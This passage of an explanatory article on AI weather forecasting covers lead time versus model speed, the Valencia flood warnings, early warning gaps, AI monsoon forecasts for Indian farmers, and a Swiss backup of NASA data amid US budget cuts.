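In Google's example, the latest weather estimate available at 14:00 describes conditions at 06:00. A half-hour model run would then deliver the forecast at 14:30, and a one-minute run would deliver it at 14:01. The faster run would cut the eight-and-a-half-hour delay since 06:00 by 29 minutes, or about 6 percent. Google gained two to three hours of lead time for rain, four to six times as much, by adding fresh satellite images.

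The tsunami centre was fast without a weather model because it has fixed criteria for which earthquakes trigger a message, so its staff don't have to debate each case. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 people in the Galápagos out of danger hours before the waves arrived.

### Speed and lead time

The speed of a forecast is how quickly a computer produces it, while lead time is how long people have before the event. If forecasters expect a river flood in three days, another 29 minutes adds less than 1 percent to the time available. If a thunderstorm will flood a valley in two hours, it adds about a quarter. But a global model is seldom the right tool for such storms. Forecasters watch these storms on radar, and programs that project the radar echoes forward already run in minutes.

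For storms between a few hours and a day away, how often a model runs matters more than how fast it runs. MeteoSwiss starts its most detailed model every three hours, so a new measurement waits 90 minutes on average for the next run. Hourly runs would cut the average wait to 30 minutes. Running the model every few minutes, as Knutti suggests, would cut it by at most another 30 minutes, and only if data assimilation could be done as often.

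The advantage of cheap reruns is clearer for rare outcomes. Suppose a destructive storm has a 1 percent chance of forming and each run in an ensemble is an independent draw. The chance that none of 51 runs shows the storm is 60 percent (0.99^51). With 500 runs, that chance falls below 1 percent. At a minute each, 500 runs on Alps would cost about 6 francs at the academic price.

Whether anyone should act on a 1 percent chance depends on what the precaution costs. A standard rule is to act when

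p > C / L

where p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. If it costs 100 francs to move equipment out of a cellar and a flood would do 20,000 francs of damage to it, moving it makes sense above 0.5 percent. If evacuating a town costs 2 million francs and would prevent harm worth 40 million, the threshold is 5 percent. Discovering a 1 percent risk would therefore justify clearing the cellar but not the town.

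The 500 runs also share the faults of one model. If its grid is too coarse to represent the storm, or the runs differ too little from one another, all 500 can miss the storm.

### Valencia had a forecast

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. In the preceding days, Spain's weather service, AEMET, had warned of heavy rain, and soon after 7:30 on the morning of the floods it raised its warning to red, the highest level. The University of Valencia had already cancelled classes. But the regional government didn't send an alert to mobile phones until 20:11, when water had been flooding towns such as Paiporta for well over an hour.

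Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, found in 2025 that the alert was late and its content wrong. It included advice to avoid travelling but no instruction to leave garages and ground floors. She considered most of the deaths avoidable. The regional government blamed the river authority, which had sent no message about the rising Poyo ravine for about two and a half hours that afternoon, but the judge held that the region was responsible for protecting the population. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, reached the emergency centre only after the alert had gone out, and he announced his resignation a year later.

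The weather forecast wasn't perfect. A gauge at Turís recorded about 770 millimetres of rain that day, far above the level that triggers a red warning. Hardly any rain fell in Paiporta itself, where the floodwater came down the ravine from the hills. A mayor can't tell from a red warning for a large area which streets will flood, or when.

An AI model that estimated the flow in the ravine from measured rain might have given Paiporta an hour or two of specific warning, though an official would still have had to act on it. The model would have needed the latest rain and river readings, not a faster weather forecast.

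### What warnings achieve

The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2023) describes a multi-hazard early warning system as a way to tell people that dangerous weather is coming and how to reduce the harm. The UN divides the work into four parts: knowing the risks, monitoring and forecasting, sending warnings, and preparing people to respond. AI weather models mainly improve monitoring and forecasting.

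In November 2026, WMO and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) counted 136 countries that report having such a system, 70 percent of all countries and 17 more than in March 2025. Jessop and colleagues, who saw a draft of the agencies' report, write that only 64 countries have capability in all four parts. The UN wants to cover everyone by the end of 2027, but UNDRR's head told Jessop's team that the UN will probably miss that target.

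A country can have a warning system that works poorly. L'Orient Today's *UN weather agency urges action to close gaps in disaster warning systems* reports on an earlier WMO assessment of 62 countries, in which half had only basic capacity and 16 percent had less. Risk knowledge is a particular weakness, with fewer than a third of countries reporting that they had it in 2025, according to WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress*. A country can't make full use of a good rain forecast if it hasn't mapped which districts flood.

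According to UN figures reported by Global Issues, disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial or comprehensive early warning systems than in countries with limited or moderate ones. The number of people affected is 3.2 times lower.

These ratios don't measure how many lives warnings save. Countries with good warnings tend to be richer, with stronger buildings and better hospitals. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) found that warning systems are also more comprehensive where strategies for reducing disaster risk are more advanced. If buildings, hospitals and planning halved mortality by themselves, warnings could account for a factor of about three at most. The comparison also relies on governments' reports about their own systems, and countries face different hazards.

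Comparing one country with itself over time is more convincing. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007, Cyclone Sidr, which was about as strong, killed between 3,000 and 4,000, although the population had roughly doubled. Better forecasts helped, but so did embankments, thousands of shelters and a large network of volunteers who went from house to house. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and the forecasts would have saved far fewer people if they had had nowhere to go.

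Some people still get no disaster warning, and others cannot act on the one they get, according to a survey that Jessop and colleagues cite from the UN draft. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, asked people in 2025 about disasters they had experienced in the previous five years, and 80 percent of those affected had received at least one warning. The share was 95 percent in East Asia and 47 percent in Central and Western Africa. In upper-middle-income countries, three quarters of the people who got a warning could act on it, but in poorer countries fewer than half could.

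If that share also holds in Central and Western Africa, fewer than a quarter of the people affected there both received a warning and could act on it. Even that figure may be too high, since a survey can only reach survivors.

The gap in sending alerts looks like the cheapest to close. With cell broadcast, phone masts send a message to every phone in range at once, without needing phone numbers. According to the draft, 38 countries have fully operational systems, 17 more are close, and extending coverage to every country and maintaining it for three years would cost an estimated 500 million dollars. But Spain already had cell broadcast in 2024, and the Valencia alert was still late.

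People also warn each other. In Nepal's August flood, the headmaster Rajendra Dawadi evacuated 900 pupils after calls from further up the valley, without any official alert. In a poor suburb of Lima, more than 60 volunteers measure rain with homemade gauges and send the readings to the authorities on WhatsApp. They know from experience roughly how many days of rain will set off a mudslide in the ravine above them. But some stop monitoring when they need to earn money, and paying the phone bill can also be difficult.

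### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest known use of AI forecasts for people with little access to good forecasts was in India in 2025. The agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states, giving the probability that the monsoon would reach their area in each of the coming weeks. A farmer who sows after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows.

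*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the messages gave probabilities. The same 30 percent chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off its fields but acceptable for one with a job in town. A message telling everyone to wait would serve only the first family.

They also held the forecasts to an unusually demanding standard, which was to beat what farmers already know. Historical averages are too easy to beat because they ignore whether the rains have started. For farmers still waiting, the chance that the monsoon starts next week is

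P(next week, given no start yet) = P(next week) / P(any time from now on)

In one region, the rains have historically started in the week after 26 June in only 9 percent of years. They start after 26 June in only about 21 percent of years, so if they haven't come by then, the chance that they start in the next week rises to 0.09 / 0.21, or about 42 percent. A farmer who sees that the rains haven't started knows roughly this much without AI.

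AI models alone didn't reliably beat this standard more than a week ahead. The team therefore combined statistics from 124 years of Indian rain gauge records with rain forecasts from ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and AI. The combined forecast gives more weight to the AI forecasts for the next few days and to the historical record for the fourth week.

In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecasts for one week ahead had an error score about 15 percent better than farmers' presumed expectations. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks. Those tests may overstate the AI models' accuracy, because the models had trained on many of the same years. The live forecasts of 2025 don't have that problem. That year the monsoon arrived early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the combined forecasts did about 20 percent better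 than fixed historical averages. The averages did unusually badly because of the stall, but the forecasts also beat farmers' presumed expectations, which are a harder standard.

In seven of the forecast areas, the rains had already started, by the team's definition, before any message went out. In another five, one message went out one to three days after the start. Aitken and colleagues left these cases out of the scores because they were failures of distribution, not of the model. Each area is about the size of Switzerland, so the rains may reach one end well before the other.

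Farmers seem to use forecasts. University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes an earlier study that gave farmers in about 250 villages a local forecast, and concludes that farmers change their decisions when accurate forecasts are available. The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the 2025 project, estimates that it likely earned farmers more than 100 dollars for each dollar the government spent, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. The estimate may be right, but nobody has measured the actual return. Kremer and Aitken warn in their paper that one season's harvests or profits can't generally show whether a forecast was worth having.

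Faster forecasts made no difference to a message sent once a week, but because the AI models took little computing, the researchers could test them on decades of past monsoons before sending anything. They used 39 past seasons, with two forecasts a week and 30 NeuralGCM ensemble members each time. If each season had eight weeks of forecasts, that makes 18,720 runs. At a minute each, one chip could finish them in 13 days. At half an hour each, ECMWF's physics-based model would occupy its 128 nodes for almost 13 months. These times assume ten-day forecasts, and the real runs were longer. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compared six AI models in this way, and the researchers used the results to choose two.

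A weather service with a modest budget could run the same kind of test on floods in the area it covers. I would be surprised if a faster daily forecast helped it more than that test would.

### Countries without supercomputers

India has its own weather supercomputers, so the monsoon project doesn't show what a poorer country could do alone. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports that NeuralGCM is due to reach 30 countries within two years. That expansion should provide a better test.

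Running the model is no longer very difficult. AIFS is open, ECMWF publishes the data needed to start it, and one good graphics chip is enough to run it. A small weather service could produce its own global forecast several times a day, or download ECMWF's finished one. The main reason to run a model locally is to adapt it to local conditions.

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) plans to do this by having researchers adapt ESFM, the Swiss foundation model, with local data. ESFM suits the task because it can take in station readings and work with gaps, and adapting a finished version needs little computing. The Swiss foreign ministry, ETH, EPFL and partners including Data Science Africa launched ICAIN in Davos in January 2024 to give countries with little computing power access to machines and expertise.

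Local data are harder to get. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that some European countries have more weather stations that meet global standards than all of Africa. Researchers need stations both to adapt the model and to check it, and they can't use the same station for both in one test. If a country has 12 usable stations and researchers set aside four for checking, only eight remain to adapt the model to the country's varied terrain. Stations also tend to be at airports and in towns, so a model could do well in the test and still be wrong in the hills where floods begin.

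Satellite data can fill part of the gap, so the Lugano archive might help. Satellite rain maps and ground temperatures cover Malawi as well as they cover Switzerland. But satellites estimate rain indirectly, and without gauges nobody can tell how large the errors are in a particular valley, so old paper records in weather offices could also be worth scanning.

Weather services may be shorter of staff than of stations. Someone has to notice when a change in the starting data makes a model forecast rain that isn't there. This happened with AIFS at ECMWF, which has specialists to find the cause, but a service with three forecasters working shifts has little time for that. James Kinyangi of the African Development Bank told Jessop and colleagues that Africa needs another 5 to 10 billion dollars for warning systems, and that more than 20 countries need help to build infrastructure, capacity and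 services. Computing a forecast costs very little by comparison, whichever kind of model produces it.

In most countries, only the national weather service or a disaster agency can issue a warning, partly to prevent conflicting messages. If a model adapted in Switzerland predicts a dangerous flood and the national forecast doesn't, ICAIN can't order an evacuation. The local forecaster has to decide whether to warn people, and will get the blame for a false alarm. A sensible first step would be to run the adapted model alongside the existing forecasts for a few rainy seasons and have local forecasters compare their accuracy.

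## What does the Swiss copy protect if US data services are cut?

The copy in Lugano would let researchers keep using NASA's past measurements if NASA deleted them or could no longer afford to provide them. It can't supply new measurements, which forecasters need every day. So far the copy has been a precaution. Congress rejected most of the cuts to US Earth science that President Donald Trump proposed for 2026, and by mid-November it hadn't settled the budget for 2027.

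### Why ETH wanted its own copy

Zurbuchen, NASA's former science chief, told SRF that he was partly motivated by the uncertainty around the climate debate. He said he had also seen some US spending cuts make the whole system less secure.

Knutti was more cautious, telling AFP in July that the US had not restricted access to the data but that decisions in the US administration are "sometimes quick, and not completely obvious", as quoted in Pakistan Today. The researchers described the cuts as a factor but not the main reason. eNCA's September story doesn't mention the cuts.

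The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, who did not work on the transfer, told SRF that scientists had long assumed useful government data would stay available indefinitely. She said they could no longer be certain of this, and that people must now move the data somewhere safe. SRF also reported that there was no sign in July 2026 that the Trump administration had deleted any NASA data.

Both can be right, because a backup of this size has to start before a cut is announced. ETH's engineers needed at least several months. In June 2025, the US Defense Department gave only a few days' notice that it would stop distributing microwave data from its ageing weather satellites, although the satellites were still working. Hurricane forecasters use the data to see through cloud. The department postponed the date by a month and then dropped the plan.

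### Cuts proposed and budgets enacted

A US president proposes a budget, committees in the House and Senate write their own versions, and only a law passed by both chambers decides the spending. The table's figures, in billions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service (2026), Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026), Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

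| Budget | Trump's request | House committee | Senate committee | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Earth science, 2026 | 1.04 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| All NASA science, 2026 | 3.91 | 6.00 | 7.30 | 7.25 |
| All NASA science, 2027 | 3.89 | 6.00 | 7.43 (draft) | Undecided |
| NOAA, 2027 | 4.54 | 5.85 | 6.2 (draft) | Undecided |

The 2026 budget request would have cut NASA's Earth science funding by more than half. It would also have ended more than 40 missions across all of NASA's science, including planetary missions and telescopes, according to *Congress passes $24.4 billion NASA budget, rejecting Trump's deep cuts*. The law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026 instead cut Earth science funding by about 2 percent from the year before.

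Congress also protected individual missions. AGU (2025) reported that the Senate committee had rejected every termination proposed for NASA science. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* says the final agreement gave the committee reports the same weight as its own text, except where the agreement stated otherwise.

For 2027, Trump again asked to cut Earth science funding by more than half, to $1.02 billion. The House committee proposed $1.33 billion, the same as it had for 2026, when the final figure was very close to the Senate's. If Congress repeats that pattern, Earth science will again avoid most of the proposed cut. But the Senate figures were still a draft in November, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) gives 11 December as the funding deadline.

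The administration has given several reasons. Its first budget summary, in May 2025, described some climate satellites as low priority and called the next Landsat mission, which photographs the land, too expensive. The 2027 request would pay for one last government Landsat satellite and then move to a commercial solution, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The request would also raise spending on human exploration of the Moon and Mars by 9 percent while cutting NASA's total budget by 23 percent. Buying images from companies may well save money. But ETH could copy NASA's files freely only because they were public, so for an archive like the one in Lugano, the licence matters as much as the price.

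The 2027 request would cut funding for NOAA's research office from $634 million to zero, while the division that runs the satellites and keeps the data archive would lose only about 5 percent. NOAA's stored data therefore look less exposed than the scientists who study them. The House committee restored nearly all of the research money. According to Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, the Senate draft also keeps the office, along with the Regional Climate Centers, which the administration has tried to close.

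### What has ended, and what is at risk

Few of the losses so far involve satellite archives. In May 2025, NOAA stopped updating its database of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars, though it left the existing records online. That summer the government took down the website that held the US national climate assessments. Experts had built both the database and the assessments from data, so a copy of the underlying measurements would not have replaced them.

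Some records will end regardless of what Congress decides. The Terra and Aqua satellites, which carry the MODIS cameras, were launched in 1999 and 2002 and no longer have enough fuel to hold their original orbits.

Future missions are more exposed to budget decisions. The 2027 request would reduce funding for a line of new Earth missions and end or delay some work on new instruments. The House committee overrode an attempt to narrow the mission of NOAA's next geostationary satellites and insisted on both a camera and a sounder, which measures temperature and humidity at many heights. The first launch is planned for 2032, so dropping the sounder now would affect forecasts in the 2030s.

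NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows that the administration planned to cut spending on NISAR, the radar satellite that may be the most useful for watching unstable slopes, from 24.5 million dollars in 2026 to 3.5 million in 2029 and nothing in 2030. Spending normally drops after launch because operating a satellite costs much less than building one, but a satellite can't produce data without an operating budget. GRACE-Continuity, the planned successor to the GRACE-FO gravity satellites, would have received 42 million dollars in 2026, compared with 133 million in 2024. If a delay left a gap between the two missions, no archive could supply the missing measurements.

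A budget passed by Congress doesn't show exactly what an agency spends. According to the House Science Committee, NASA had not published its 2026 spending plan by 20 April, almost three months after the budget became law. Without the plan, outsiders couldn't tell how much each programme was getting.

### What a copy preserves

If NASA's servers went offline, researchers in Lugano could still train models on the copied files, repeat old experiments and compare a new flood with earlier ones. The copy would also help if someone quietly altered the US version, provided ETH kept checksums, short codes computed from each file that change if the file does.

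NASA's data are probably more likely to become slower to use than to be deleted. NASA pays a cloud company to store its archive, and if the agency shrinks, it might move rarely used files to slower storage, limit downloads or answer fewer questions. ETH's copy protects Swiss researchers in either case. How much it would protect anyone else depends on who gets access to it.

Recalibration is harder to replace. Suppose a sensor loses 0.5 percent of its sensitivity each year and nobody notices. After ten years its images are about 5 percent too dark, and a model trained on them might wrongly detect changes in forests. NASA's specialists look for such drift by pointing instruments at the Moon or at stable deserts, then reprocess the whole record. A frozen copy keeps the error, which ETH could correct only with the raw signals, the calibration measurements, NASA's software and people who understand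 all three.

The documentation is mostly public, so ETH could copy that too. But many oddities of a 20-year-old instrument are known only to the people who built it or have worked with it for years. If NASA laid them off, Swiss scientists would have to hire them or rediscover those oddities.

### Will ETH keep it up to date?

ETH doesn't appear to have said whether it will add new NASA data regularly. C2SM updates its main collection of climate model results every week, but hasn't updated some older ones since March 2019.

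Storage would be a bigger obstacle than the network to keeping the copy current. SWOT and NISAR together produce about 100 terabytes a day by NASA's earlier estimate. Copying all of that continuously would take 9 gigabits per second, less than a tenth of the capacity of a fast research link, but it would add 36 petabytes a year, more than a third of the present copy. At that rate, CSCS would fill another tape library the size of its current one in about three and a half years. Updating only the collections that people use and leaving the rest as a dated backup would be more sensible.

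An archive that is no longer updated would still be good for training AI, but it would be nearly useless for monitoring mountains. If a slope starts to move in 2028, an archive that ends in 2026 won't show the movement.

### What forecasts lose when measurements stop

In January 2026, ECMWF's director general, Florian Pappenberger, told AFP that the US was "still a reliable supplier of data for forecasts" and that the centre had seen no operational impact from the announced cuts (*US cuts in funding risk climate research 'blind' spots*, 2026). But he also called the loss of observations worrying for any forecaster, because forecast quality depends directly on them.

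Weather centres can measure that dependence by rerunning old forecasts with one kind of observation withheld. ECMWF did this for Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west and struck New Jersey in October 2012. The real forecasts had predicted the turn days ahead. Reruns without any data from polar-orbiting satellites gave no useful guidance four to five days beforehand that the storm would hit New Jersey. Any US budget cut would remove much less data than that, because Europe operates some of those satellites.

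In another ECMWF experiment, withholding all aircraft measurements made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at flight altitude up to 15 percent worse. A year later the pandemic grounded most aircraft, and the number of aircraft reports fell by about three quarters. ECMWF's researchers found that this had a modest effect on forecasts, which was hard to separate from normal variation between years, partly because other observations made up for some of the loss. A forecasting centre could therefore lose a satellite's data and find no clear effect for months, until it needed the data to forecast a storm like Sandy.

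In a study published in 2013, the British Met Office estimated that satellites accounted for 64 percent of the total reduction in one-day forecast error from observations, and that one European satellite, Metop-A, accounted for about 25 percent. Losing Metop-A would have removed less than that, because the remaining instruments would have contributed more. The figures are old, but they show why forecasters want several satellites that can partly replace each other.

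Ocean measurements would decline more slowly. The US is a major funder of the robotic floats that drift under water and surface to send their readings to satellites. Each float lasts only a few years, so the network would shrink gradually if the US stopped replacing its own. Carlo Buontempo, who directs the EU's Copernicus climate service, told AFP that losing deep-ocean observation would "make us blind for a number of years". Archived readings would not show how much heat the ocean had absorbed after they were taken.

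### Why a trained AI model still needs today's data

An AI weather model must start each forecast from current weather conditions, even if it was trained on petabytes of data, and the forecast will be unreliable if those starting conditions are wrong.

A simple rule shows roughly how much is at stake. If small forecast errors double every d days, and missing observations make the starting error larger by a fraction r, then

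lost lead time = d × log₂(1 + r)

If forecast errors double every two days, as assumed here, a starting error 10 percent larger shortens lead time by about 7 hours, slightly more than Google gained between WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3. A starting error twice as large shortens it by two days. If all observations stopped, the weather centre could only continue from its last forecast, and within about two weeks its forecasts would be little better than the average for the season.

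Models that learn directly from satellite signals, like Earth-o1, do not need data assimilation, but they still have this dependence. They may be more sensitive to a change of satellite, because they need training data from a period when the old and new instruments were both in orbit. An archive that ended before the new satellite launched would contain no examples of its signal. Training such a model with some measurements hidden should at least help it cope when one instrument fails.

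### The NOAA data and other rescue efforts

SRF reported in July that another 40 petabytes from NOAA would reach Switzerland over the following months. ETH had apparently not reported any progress publicly by early December, but that doesn't necessarily mean the transfer was delayed. If the NASA copy took a year, copying 40 petabytes at the same average speed would take almost five months, so the transfer would last until about mid-December even if the engineers had started at once.

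ETH has not said which NOAA collections it wants. NOAA holds records from weather satellites, US weather radars, balloons, ground stations and ocean buoys. Some of this data exists elsewhere, since weather services exchange observations every day and ECMWF has its own archive in Bologna. The US radar record would be more worth copying than temperature readings that are already stored elsewhere, and it would also give AI models many examples of violent local storms.

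In February 2025, Harvard Law School's library released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the US government's public catalogue. The Swiss copy is more than 6,000 times as large as this archive, which totals about 16 terabytes, but Harvard's covers many subjects besides climate. The library also added digital signatures so that users can check that nobody has changed the files. The archive was never meant to hold NASA's huge satellite collections, so it overlaps very little with the Swiss copy.

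A copy of the billion-dollar disaster database would have gone out of date without someone to add new disasters. Climate Central, a US non-profit, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the database at NOAA, and relaunched it in October 2025. Smith could keep it updated because he knew how to combine insurance claims, crop losses and government payments into one estimate. His first update covered the first half of 2025 and counted 14 disasters that together cost about $101 billion.
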